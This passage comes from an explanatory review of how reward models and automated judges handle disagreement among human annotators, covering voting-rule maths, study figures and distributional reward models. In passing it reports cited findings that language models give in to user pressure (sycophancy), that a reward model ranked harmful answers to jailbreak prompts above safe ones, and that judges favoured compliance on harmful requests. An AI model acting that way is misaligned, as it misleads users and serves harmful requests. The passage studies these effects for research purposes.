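The formula assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on their first, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it. For the earlier annotators who share the same taste and err 10% of the time, both disagreement rates should be 18%, so τ should be 0. If half of them remember and copy their first answers, self-contradiction falls to 9% and τ appears to be 0.18. With a threshold of 0.15, the rule would then lead to personalising for people who all want the same thing.

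Researchers can make it harder for annotators to copy their earlier answers by waiting longer and swapping the order of the responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both and found annotators highly consistent, though they were judging how similar two responses were, not which they preferred. Preferences may be less stable. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated comparisons after three days, they chose the same side only 68% of the time. But people's tastes can change during a long delay, and the formula would count this change as noise.

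Another convenient assumption is that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and the rest divide equally between A and B. If those without a preference pick the longer response three times in four, and A is longer, A will win 60% of the vote. The average preference is 0, but it appears to be 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the bias of such choices is unknown, we can no longer work out even the average preference from the votes. A "no preference" option reduces this problem as long as people use it honestly.

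### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that researchers should check whether annotators have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues had little relation to each other. Many apparently had no opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists and political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Survey results often change considerably when people can say "I don't know".

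People can also form a sincere preference while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. A medical treatment sounds better with a 90% survival rate than with a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues call the resulting answers constructed preferences and place them in a list of four kinds of annotation response:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
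|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot, which may change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty question | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though not always a settled one | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

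They accept that an unstable preference can still be useful. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts plausibly has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn it. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way, because some answers reflect no preference and others depend on features that a model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

The list also shows a weakness in simple repeats. If a striking phrase in the prompt produced the annotator's first answer, it may well produce the same answer a week later. The formula would then count a constructed preference as a persistent one. Changing the wording or the order between the two rounds would be a stricter test, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both.

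### Do similar prompts reveal instability?

Existing datasets rarely ask the same person to rate the same material twice on purpose, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where this had happened by accident. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same participant had scored near-identical material. The scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 136 of these pairs (20%), which they treat as evidence of inconsistent preferences. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM ratings gave 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which ratings count as comparable.

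Only 65 of the 136 cases involved the same reply, so most were not repeats of the same judgement. In another 70, the participant had scored different replies to the same prompt, and the scores most likely differed because one reply was better. The 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

For a closer analysis, the researchers kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same correct explanation of geocaching rules at 89 and then 15. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

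The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels are their interpretation, since nobody asked the participants what they were thinking. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes, partly because the researchers treated generic content as a sign that a real preference was unlikely.

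These cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to the same words, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only cases that were already inconsistent, as they acknowledge. Context may also explain some of the differences, since PRISM participants scored replies alongside others and in the middle of conversations. A greeting might deserve a lower score next to a friendlier one. The sample also provides little evidence about value judgements, which concern the researchers most, because only four of the 44 cases had value-laden content.

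Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. It has no exact repeats, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar prompts rated by up to 100 annotators. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asked about the abuse of a cat in much more graphic detail than the other prompt in its pair. Different scores for those pairs may therefore reflect careful reading rather than noise.

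One researcher judged the other three pairs to be equivalent. On these, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points, which looks like much better evidence of instability. The results for each pair are less clear:

- Two prompts about the education of Goldman Sachs executives produced such large differences only 5% of the time.
- Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems did so 24% of the time. However, the average ratings were 80 and 65, which suggests that annotators as a group found one request more harmful than the other.
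- Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app did so 22% of the time, though their average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49.

The security pair is the most persuasive of the three because, on average, annotators saw no difference between the prompts. But real disagreement could also explain this result. One prompt specified that the researcher would not exploit the flaws, and the other asked for detailed steps. Some annotators may consistently find such a disclaimer reassuring, while others find it suspicious. Their ratings would move in opposite directions and leave the averages equal, even though each annotator would give the same answer if they saw the same prompt again.

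Ratings of similar prompts can show that wording affects people's scores, but only asking people to rate the same prompt again can show whether the effect is a passing reaction or a stable opinion about something in the wording.

### The filter that changes the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. If the filter removes noise, those verdicts had depended on that noise. The interpretation therefore depends on how the filter defines inconsistency.

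The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they measured how much the annotator's ratings varied across the prompts in that theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio means the annotator rates prompts within a theme similarly. The researchers then split the annotators at the median.

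This procedure never compares two ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who scores every prompt about self-harm 100 will get a ratio of 0. One who gives 100 to a request for methods but 20 to a request from a worried parent will get a higher ratio, even if they would give the same scores again next week. Dividing by the annotator's overall variation corrects for people who use only a small part of the scale, but not for people who make finer distinctions within a theme.

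Finer distinctions could also explain the results. Annotators below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. But people who consider some requests on a sensitive theme innocent will also give more varied ratings with a lower average. If that happened here, the filter removed a more lenient point of view.

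The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers simulated votes by drawing five annotators at a time and taking the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts would change with any smaller pool of annotators, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

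Other findings in the same analysis point towards real preferences. On average, annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than chance would predict. The analysis found no separate cluster of unreliable people, and demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not screen out inconsistent annotators by background. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure of consistency would improve a reward model. It is also unclear whether denoising algorithms that give less weight to unusual annotators would improve one, since a person can be unusual without being unreliable.

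### Ratings and direct choices

PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, whereas a standard reward model learns from choices. A participant who scores everything lower on a bad day will seem inconsistent from their ratings, even if they would still choose the same responses. An early study of language models found that preferences can also differ between ratings and choices for other reasons.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both forms of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, a small model of the time. Annotators either rated each response separately from 1 to 7 or compared the two directly, with "equal" as an option. After the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, the two forms agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs. Chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement, given how often each form favoured each option, so kappa was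 only about 0.11.

In about three-quarters of the conflicts, one form produced a tie and the other a preference. The two forms produced opposite preferences on 14% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time. The conflicts were concentrated on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, where a small change in emphasis could alter the result.

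The study had 26 annotators, apparently with 13 assigned to each form, so the conflicts include differences between people as well as between forms. The 59% figure therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people contradicted themselves. Having the same people use both forms, and repeat one of them, could separate these effects.

Still, the choice between ratings and direct comparisons had practical consequences. The researchers built one system using ratings and another using comparisons, and people evaluated both against an older OpenAI model. When the evaluators made direct comparisons, the system built from comparisons won 45% of the time and the system built from ratings won 39%. When the evaluators gave ratings, the two systems performed almost equally. The models are now obsolete, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing datasets that collected preferences in different forms,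 such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### A consistent answer to a different question

Suppose annotators must choose which response is more helpful to someone who has lost their job. Response A lists the steps for claiming benefits, and response B offers sympathy. All the annotators are certain of their answers, but 70% take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, while 30% take it to mean emotionally supportive and choose B.

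The people who choose B will pass every repeat test, making the same choice next week, with the responses in reverse order, or when asked which response "assists the user" better. They will also be consistent across other conversations, because they always apply the same criterion. Different people will disagree 42% of the time and nobody will contradict themselves, so τ will be 0.84, the highest value possible for this vote, and the recommendation under the rule will be to personalise.

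People who interpret "helpful" differently may share the same values, and a clearer question may be enough to resolve their disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues call these differences in interpretation a failure of measurement invariance, and point out that consistency tests cannot detect them. Saravanan and colleagues also accept that persistent disagreement can come from either different interpretations of the task or different values.

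Researchers can detect different interpretations of a question by interviewing annotators about what they took it to mean, or by checking whether groups that answer most questions alike diverge on a particular one. A more direct test is to state the criterion and have the same people judge the pair again. If the disagreement disappears, it came from how they interpreted the question, but if it remains, they probably want different things, or at least apply the criterion differently.

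## What do standard reward models and automated judges do when people disagree?

A standard reward model has to combine people's conflicting choices into one score for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. For a reward model, a response's equivalent total is the share of annotators who prefer it to each rival, added up over all rivals. Dividing that total by the number of rivals gives the response's average chance of beating another response and leaves the ranking unchanged.

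### Why scores follow the Borda count

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the model can give any response any score. Training then stops at the point where no small change to a score would reduce the loss. At that point, the following holds for every response:

sum of its predicted chances against each rival = sum of its observed shares against each rival

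The right-hand side is the Borda total. The left-hand side is the predicted total, which puts responses in the same order as their scores. If A scores higher than B, the model predicts that A has a better chance than B against any third response, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and because the two sides are equal, so is its Borda total. The proof allows for a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.

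Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Solving the equations for this case gives the predictions in the last column.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Trained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But A's Borda total is 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6), while B's is 1.4 (0.4 + 1.0) and C's is 0.4. The model therefore scores B about 0.31 above A and wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. Every predicted share in the table is wrong, although the shares for each response add up to its correct Borda total.

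A response that wins every head-to-head majority vote, as A does, is called a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), if the last stage of training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the language model would always produce the response with the highest Borda count, which is B in this example.

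### How a third response changes the winner

B wins only because C is included, although nobody ranks C first. Annotators who prefer B rank C above A, while those who prefer A rank B above C. If developers leave C out of the data, the only remaining comparison gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, so the trained model ranks A first even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

The ranking also depends on how often C appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* states the theorem for any distribution of candidate responses. A response's Borda score is then its expected chance of beating a candidate drawn from that distribution. If A and B are equally common, B ranks first if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates, and A ranks first if C makes up less.

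The candidates usually come from language models, so the choice of language model can affect which response ranks highest. Switching to a model that writes more responses like C could reverse the order of A and B, even with the same annotators. Besides hiding some preferences, candidates that are too alike can therefore change how training combines the preferences it does record.

The theorem doesn't show how closely a large neural network would follow the Borda count in real training, where conditions are messier. Many datasets compare only two responses to a prompt, in which case the Borda winner is the majority's choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also notes that a reward model has to generalise across prompts from a sparse sample of comparisons, which obscures the voting rule. The candidates in the vote may then be kinds of response, such as a numbered list and a short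 paragraph, which appear under thousands of prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the result in a small simulation. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value to everyone, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its value to half the people and nothing to the rest. The average worth therefore rose with the number, but the Borda count dropped by about half at 0.8 because half the people ranked those higher options last. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

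### When Borda is a reasonable rule

The Borda count works well if disagreement is only noise that affects all responses alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training then ranks responses by their average utility to people. The proof requires each person's deviations from the average to be independent across responses and to follow the same distribution for each response. Passing moods and small misjudgements may roughly fit this description, so standard training is a sensible way to handle such noise.

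Persistent disagreement may not fit a standard reward model. In one example, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value response B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values response C at 2. A has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers A to either alternative. But training ranks B first because its Borda total, the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each alternative, is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for A.

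No algorithm that learns only from pooled choices can always recover average utility. Suppose half of people value response B at 3 more than response A, and the other half value it at 1 less. On average, B is better by 1. If instead half value B at 1 more and the other half value it at 3 less, A is better by 1. A choice shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly, so both populations split their votes evenly and the algorithm gets the same data from both.

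There is also an argument for the Borda count, which gives everyone's ranking the same weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals a response's average percentile in people's individual rankings, so someone who would gain enormously from a response has no more influence than someone who mildly prefers it. In the college chatbot example, this works against the students who need the Pell Grant. In other cases, it would stop a small group with extreme preferences from dominating, which the researchers warn could happen if developers maximised average utility.

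The Borda count is therefore harder to defend when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, or when the way developers happened to produce the candidate responses makes them an unrepresentative sample of the alternatives.

The rule can also reward dishonesty. In the first example, annotators who prefer A could help it by claiming to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a third of them did this, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this and would need to know how developers combine the votes. Users who rate a chatbot's answers on a political subject might be more motivated.

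Developers could apply a different voting rule to the same data. The pairwise shares are enough to calculate several others, including some that always select a Condorcet winner when there is one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a rule that can divide the probability among several responses. It would always choose A in the first example. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, it would divide the probability among all three.

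### Score gaps on divided pairs

The theorem concerns the order of the scores, while Zhang and colleagues tested the size of the gaps between them. They think the gap should be wide when annotators agree on a winner and narrow when annotators are divided. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and evaluated them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

The researchers trained a standard Bradley–Terry model and a regression model that predicts the helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5, that annotators gave in HelpSteer2. Both were based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. The researchers trained one version of each model on combined labels and another on every annotator's label.

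The regression model trained on combined labels gave the following average gaps:

| Pairs in HelpSteer2 | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging pairs much like agreed ones. These figures support a slightly weaker claim, since 1.22 is about halfway between the gap for agreed preferences and the gap for ties. Surprisingly, the gap is wider for the sharpest disagreements than for diverging pairs in general. Perhaps when two responses are very different, such as a refusal and a full answer, people have more to disagree about and the model can also tell the responses apart more easily.

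Keeping every label made the Bradley–Terry model less confident on MultiPref but did not solve the problem. Its average confidence in the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. The researchers report that divided and agreed pairs still received similar score gaps, and that small gaps identified the most divided pairs no better than chance.

When developers keep every label, a Bradley–Terry model can in principle give a small score gap to a pair of responses that divides people, so a large gap is a failure of prediction. To give a new divided pair a small gap, the model would have to predict the disagreement from the text. Even then, the gap would look the same as one between two responses that everyone finds equally good.

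Larger reward models available at the time were also overconfident. On MultiPref, the average confidence of Skywork-Reward, which has 27 billion parameters, was 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and still 76% when most of them had called a tie.

### Judges that pick a winner

Many developers evaluate language models with automated judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses in place of people. Zhang and colleagues gave the same pairs to one such judge, using a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark that let it declare a tie. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

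| Annotators' judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences for opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often for pairs that divided annotators as for pairs they agreed on. The result is less clear on HelpSteer2, where the judge's rate of naming a winner for divided pairs was closer to its rate for ties. But on both datasets, it named a winner for the most sharply divided pairs at least as often as for agreed ones.

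Whether a judge is wrong to pick a winner when people disagree depends on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when disagreement is likely. But a pair of responses can count as diverging even when people split three to one, and if the judge is meant to identify the response most people prefer, picking the majority's choice is correct. A verdict that doesn't show dissent is a problem mainly when developers treat it as a measure of quality that everyone would accept.

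The format of the question also affects how often a judge picks a winner. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time used only about 20 different values, so it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. The researchers then asked the judge to compare directly 3,662 tied pairs in which a reference standard favoured one response. It named a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. A tie may therefore reflect a coarse scale rather than a judgement that two responses are equally good, though the study didn't measure human disagreement.

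More seriously, judges may consistently favour one side of a dispute. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref response pairs that annotators disagreed about and whose prompts came from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%, with ties in the rest.

When both responses were refusals, the judge preferred some styles to others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons with refusals that did not. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%. Refusals that criticised the user's request or values won 65%, so politeness alone does not explain the judge's preferences.

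These results include the judge's preferences but no comparable figure for the annotators. If three of the four annotators also favoured compliance in most of the pairs, the judge agreed with the majority. Even then, the developer of a cautious model would have reason to worry, because a model that refuses whenever some people consider a request unsafe would lose most of these comparisons.

A similar problem arose with ambiguous requests, where a model can answer several plausible readings or ask the user which one they meant. When the judge scored responses individually out of 10, it gave an average of 8.48 to those that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. The responses came from three language models, so differences in their writing may account for part of the gap. But a user with a simple request in mind may well prefer a short question to a long answer,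 and developers who relied on the judge's scores would favour the long answer.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendencies in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an automated judge to compare models on real users' prompts. They used one of their own reward models to find the 50 prompts (5%) most likely to divide people, then read them all. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In another six, a model had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different response in five. These numbers are small, but even a few such prompts can favor models that respond in the ways the judge prefers.

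### Twenty-five people per response

With three to five votes, it is hard to tell a slightly divided pair from a deeply divided one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgements per item, using 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs, which produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

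The researchers measured how divided the ratings of a response were with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of annotators who gave each rating. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 1 when people divide evenly between two ratings. It reaches its maximum of about 2.32 when they divide evenly among all five. The judgements in the study often had high entropy, both for ratings and for comparisons.

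Entropy ignores the distance between ratings. If half the annotators give a 4 and half give a 5, the entropy is 1, the same as if half gave a 1 and half gave a 5. A response with high entropy may therefore be one that some people love and others hate, or one that people find hard to place on the scale.

For comparisons, Jiang and colleagues selected divided pairs with another measure:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

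If 12 people prefer one response, 8 prefer the other and 5 call a tie, disagreement is 0.42. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 both when 10 people prefer each response and 5 call a tie, and when all 25 call a tie. This measure therefore cannot distinguish opposing preferences from no preference, even though the data include the ties needed to do so.

The researchers then compared the average human judgements with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four automated judges, including one based on GPT-4o. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to the response. All three kinds of score correlated substantially less with human judgements on divided items than on the full set. They also correlated less on items that people considered similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly calibrated where people's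 preferences differ. They report consistent results when the items were selected in other ways.

Part of this drop would occur even if the models were equally good on all items. The most divided responses tend to have similar averages, since ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, and correlations are usually weaker when there is less variation to predict. The averages of divided responses are also less certain. With 25 ratings, the standard error is 0.1 if people divide evenly between 3 and 4, and 0.4 if they divide evenly between 1 and 5. A fairer test would compare the divided responses with responses that people agree on and whose averages vary just as little.

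The study shows that a model's score is a less reliable guide to the average opinion on these responses, whatever the reason. This matters in reinforcement learning because a difference in scores between two responses affects what the language model produces, even if people on average consider them equally good.

### Do newer models do better?

No study appears to have directly repeated this test with models from 2026, though several from that year address parts of it. The closest is *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), in which five people labelled each turn of a conversation. An automated judge's yes-or-no judgements were 93% accurate where all five people agreed, 80% where a majority agreed, and about 76% where the most common label had no majority.

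On a graded scale, the judge's accuracy fell from 63% on items where annotators fully agreed to 34% on items without a majority. Human accuracy fell from 100% to 47%, apparently because it measures how often individual annotators matched the combined label. The judge therefore trailed people by 37 points when they fully agreed, but by only 13 when there was no majority. This suggests that low accuracy on divided items comes largely from the lack of a clear answer to match.

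Comparing two automated judges may help find cases where people disagree, which one judge's verdict would not show. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to label whether language models gave in to pressure from users. The judges agreed on at least 95.7% of replies in every set-up. Three people then labelled a sample that deliberately included 60 replies on which the judges had disagreed. Agreement among the three people (kappa) was 0.79 on the whole sample but only 0.46 on those 60, where their majority sided with Claude in 29 cases and GPT in 27. Whether a model gave in to pressure has a more definite answer than which of two chatbot responses is better, so comparing judges may work less well for preferences.

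Models can also express uncertainty when the answer options allow it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked language models questions about the reasoning in court opinions, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as one of the answers. The models were less certain on questions where three human annotators disagreed. This is evidence that language models are not always decisive when people disagree, although the questions were about interpretation rather than taste.

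An automated judge's poor performance on individual pairs may matter little if the goal is to rank models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that automated judges contradict themselves, and disagree with people, mostly when two options are close in quality. These comparisons contribute least to an overall ranking, so a judge's performance on them poorly predicts whether it will rank the models as people would.

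*Whose Gold?* (2026) found a similar contrast between individual pairs and rankings among human annotators. In a subset of MultiPref, majorities of experts and of ordinary annotators chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. Both groups still ranked the six language models behind the responses in the same order, although six models are too few to show that rankings are generally this stable. The groups diverged about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close, so close contests did not explain the reversals. Because a reward model learns from individual pairs, replacing the experts with ordinary annotators would reverse about one in eleven of its majority labels.

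## Can a reward model learn how divided people are?

Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores or votes, still receive only the prompt and the response. They have to learn from past disagreements which kinds of text divide people.

### A mean and a standard deviation

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response two numbers, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a normal distribution (a bell curve) of how much the response is worth to different people or under different criteria. To predict a choice between A and B, imagine drawing one value at random from each curve. The chance that A's value is higher is

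P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A has a mean of 3, B has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will choose A. If both standard deviations are 0.25, it predicts 99.8%. Training fits both numbers to the recorded choices, as it fits the scores in the Bradley–Terry model.

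The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic that merges comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses, and how much from the spread around each response:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The model trained on both predicted relatively more spread than the other two, even though its training data didn't show which criterion each comparison used.

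The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the merged data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. The researchers also trained a categorical version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, and ranked responses by the score each would exceed 99% of the time. With this pessimistic estimate, the harmful answer ranked higher for 13% of the prompts. The categorical version was about two percentage points less accurate than the standard model on helpfulness.

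These experiments show that a model can detect a mixture of two labelling instructions. They do not compare the model's predicted spread with the votes of several people on the same pair.

The 2023 method also has a mathematical weakness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. For instance, means of 6 and 4 with standard deviations of 2 give the same 76% as the example above. A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, although the r² measure is unaffected because it is a ratio.

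The paper solves this by adding two quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 2 and a 16% chance of exceeding 4. Only a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1 fit both figures. If the chances were 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 3, but the standard deviation would be about 2.

In the experiments, an existing reward model or automated judges supplied the threshold labels, rather than people. When training on MultiPref, these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But RewardBench tests whether a model picks the right response, not whether it predicts disagreement, and some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the stronger models that supplied the labels. The learned standard deviations may also partly reflect how hard those models' scores are to predict,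 rather than how much people differ.

### Predicting every kind of vote

Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale in a different way, by using the strength of each preference. Their model also gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, but it predicts five kinds of vote instead of two. It does this in three steps:

1. Subtract B's distribution from A's to get a distribution of the difference between their scores.
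2. Divide this distribution at fixed cut-offs. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs with a minus sign apply to B.
3. Take the share of the distribution in each range as the predicted share of that vote.

The table gives the predictions for a pair with means of 3 and 2, assuming that the two scores vary independently.

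| Vote | Both standard deviations 1 | Both standard deviations 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 36% | 8% |
| A slightly better | 28% | 84% |
| Tie | 22% | 8% |
| B slightly better | 11% | almost 0% |
| B significantly better | 4% | almost 0% |

The gap between the means is the same in both columns, but the votes differ. With the larger standard deviations, over a third of people strongly prefer A and about 14% prefer B. With the smaller ones, nearly everyone slightly prefers A. A single score for each response could not distinguish these two pairs.

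Training compares the predicted shares with all the annotators' votes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. Suppose two of four annotators find A significantly better, one finds A slightly better, and one finds B slightly better. The loss is 0.35 for the predictions in the first column and 3.1 for those in the second, mostly because the predicted share of votes for B is close to zero in the second column. Training would therefore favour the larger standard deviations.

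During training, the model also allows for the similarity of the two responses. If A and B are nearly the same, someone who likes one will probably like the other, so their scores should rise and fall together. The researchers estimate this correlation, ρ, from the share of annotators who called a tie, scaled by a constant that they tuned. The standard deviation of the difference is then

√(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

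If both standard deviations are 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 to 1. After training, the model uses only the means and standard deviations, because the share of ties is unknown for a new pair.

For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating from 1 to 5. It ranks responses by expected rating and measures how divisive each one is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. For example, a response with 30% 1s and 30% 5s gets 0.09, while one with 5% 1s and 40% 5s gets 0.02.

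This measure detects only extreme opposition. If half the annotators give a response a 2 and the other half a 4, it counts as no more divisive than a response that everyone rates 3.

### Finding the divided pairs

The researchers tested the models on the same 500 unseen pairs from each dataset that they had used for standard reward models. Accuracy is how often a model agrees with an individual annotator's preference, so even a perfect model scores below 100% when annotators disagree.

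AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well each model detects significantly diverging preferences. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen pair that divided people as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. For single-score models, a smaller gap between the two scores counts as a sign of division. For the mean-and-variance models, the gap is judged relative to the predicted standard deviations.

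| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, five kinds of vote | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

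All the single-score models, including two larger ones from other developers, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. The distributional models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Predicting five kinds of vote improved detection without reducing accuracy. The 2023 method, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, was barely better than chance at choosing the preferred response in MultiPref.

These results are modest. Suppose annotators are sharply divided on 75 of 500 pairs, the same share as in HelpSteer2, and a developer uses a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 to flag the 50 it scores as most likely to be divided. If the detector's scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 15 of the flagged pairs will be divided, compared with seven or eight if the developer had picked 50 at random. The detector would still miss about 60 divided pairs.

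Each AUROC also has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07 or 0.08 because the test sets contain so few divided pairs. The advantage over single-score models appears in both datasets, but the classifier's lead over the mean-and-variance model could be partly due to chance.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found similar limits when predicting disagreement from an item's features alone. The predicted and observed variance in people's ratings had a moderate positive correlation. Disagreement was harder to predict for items with strongly opposed ratings, and models often underestimated how opposed those ratings were.

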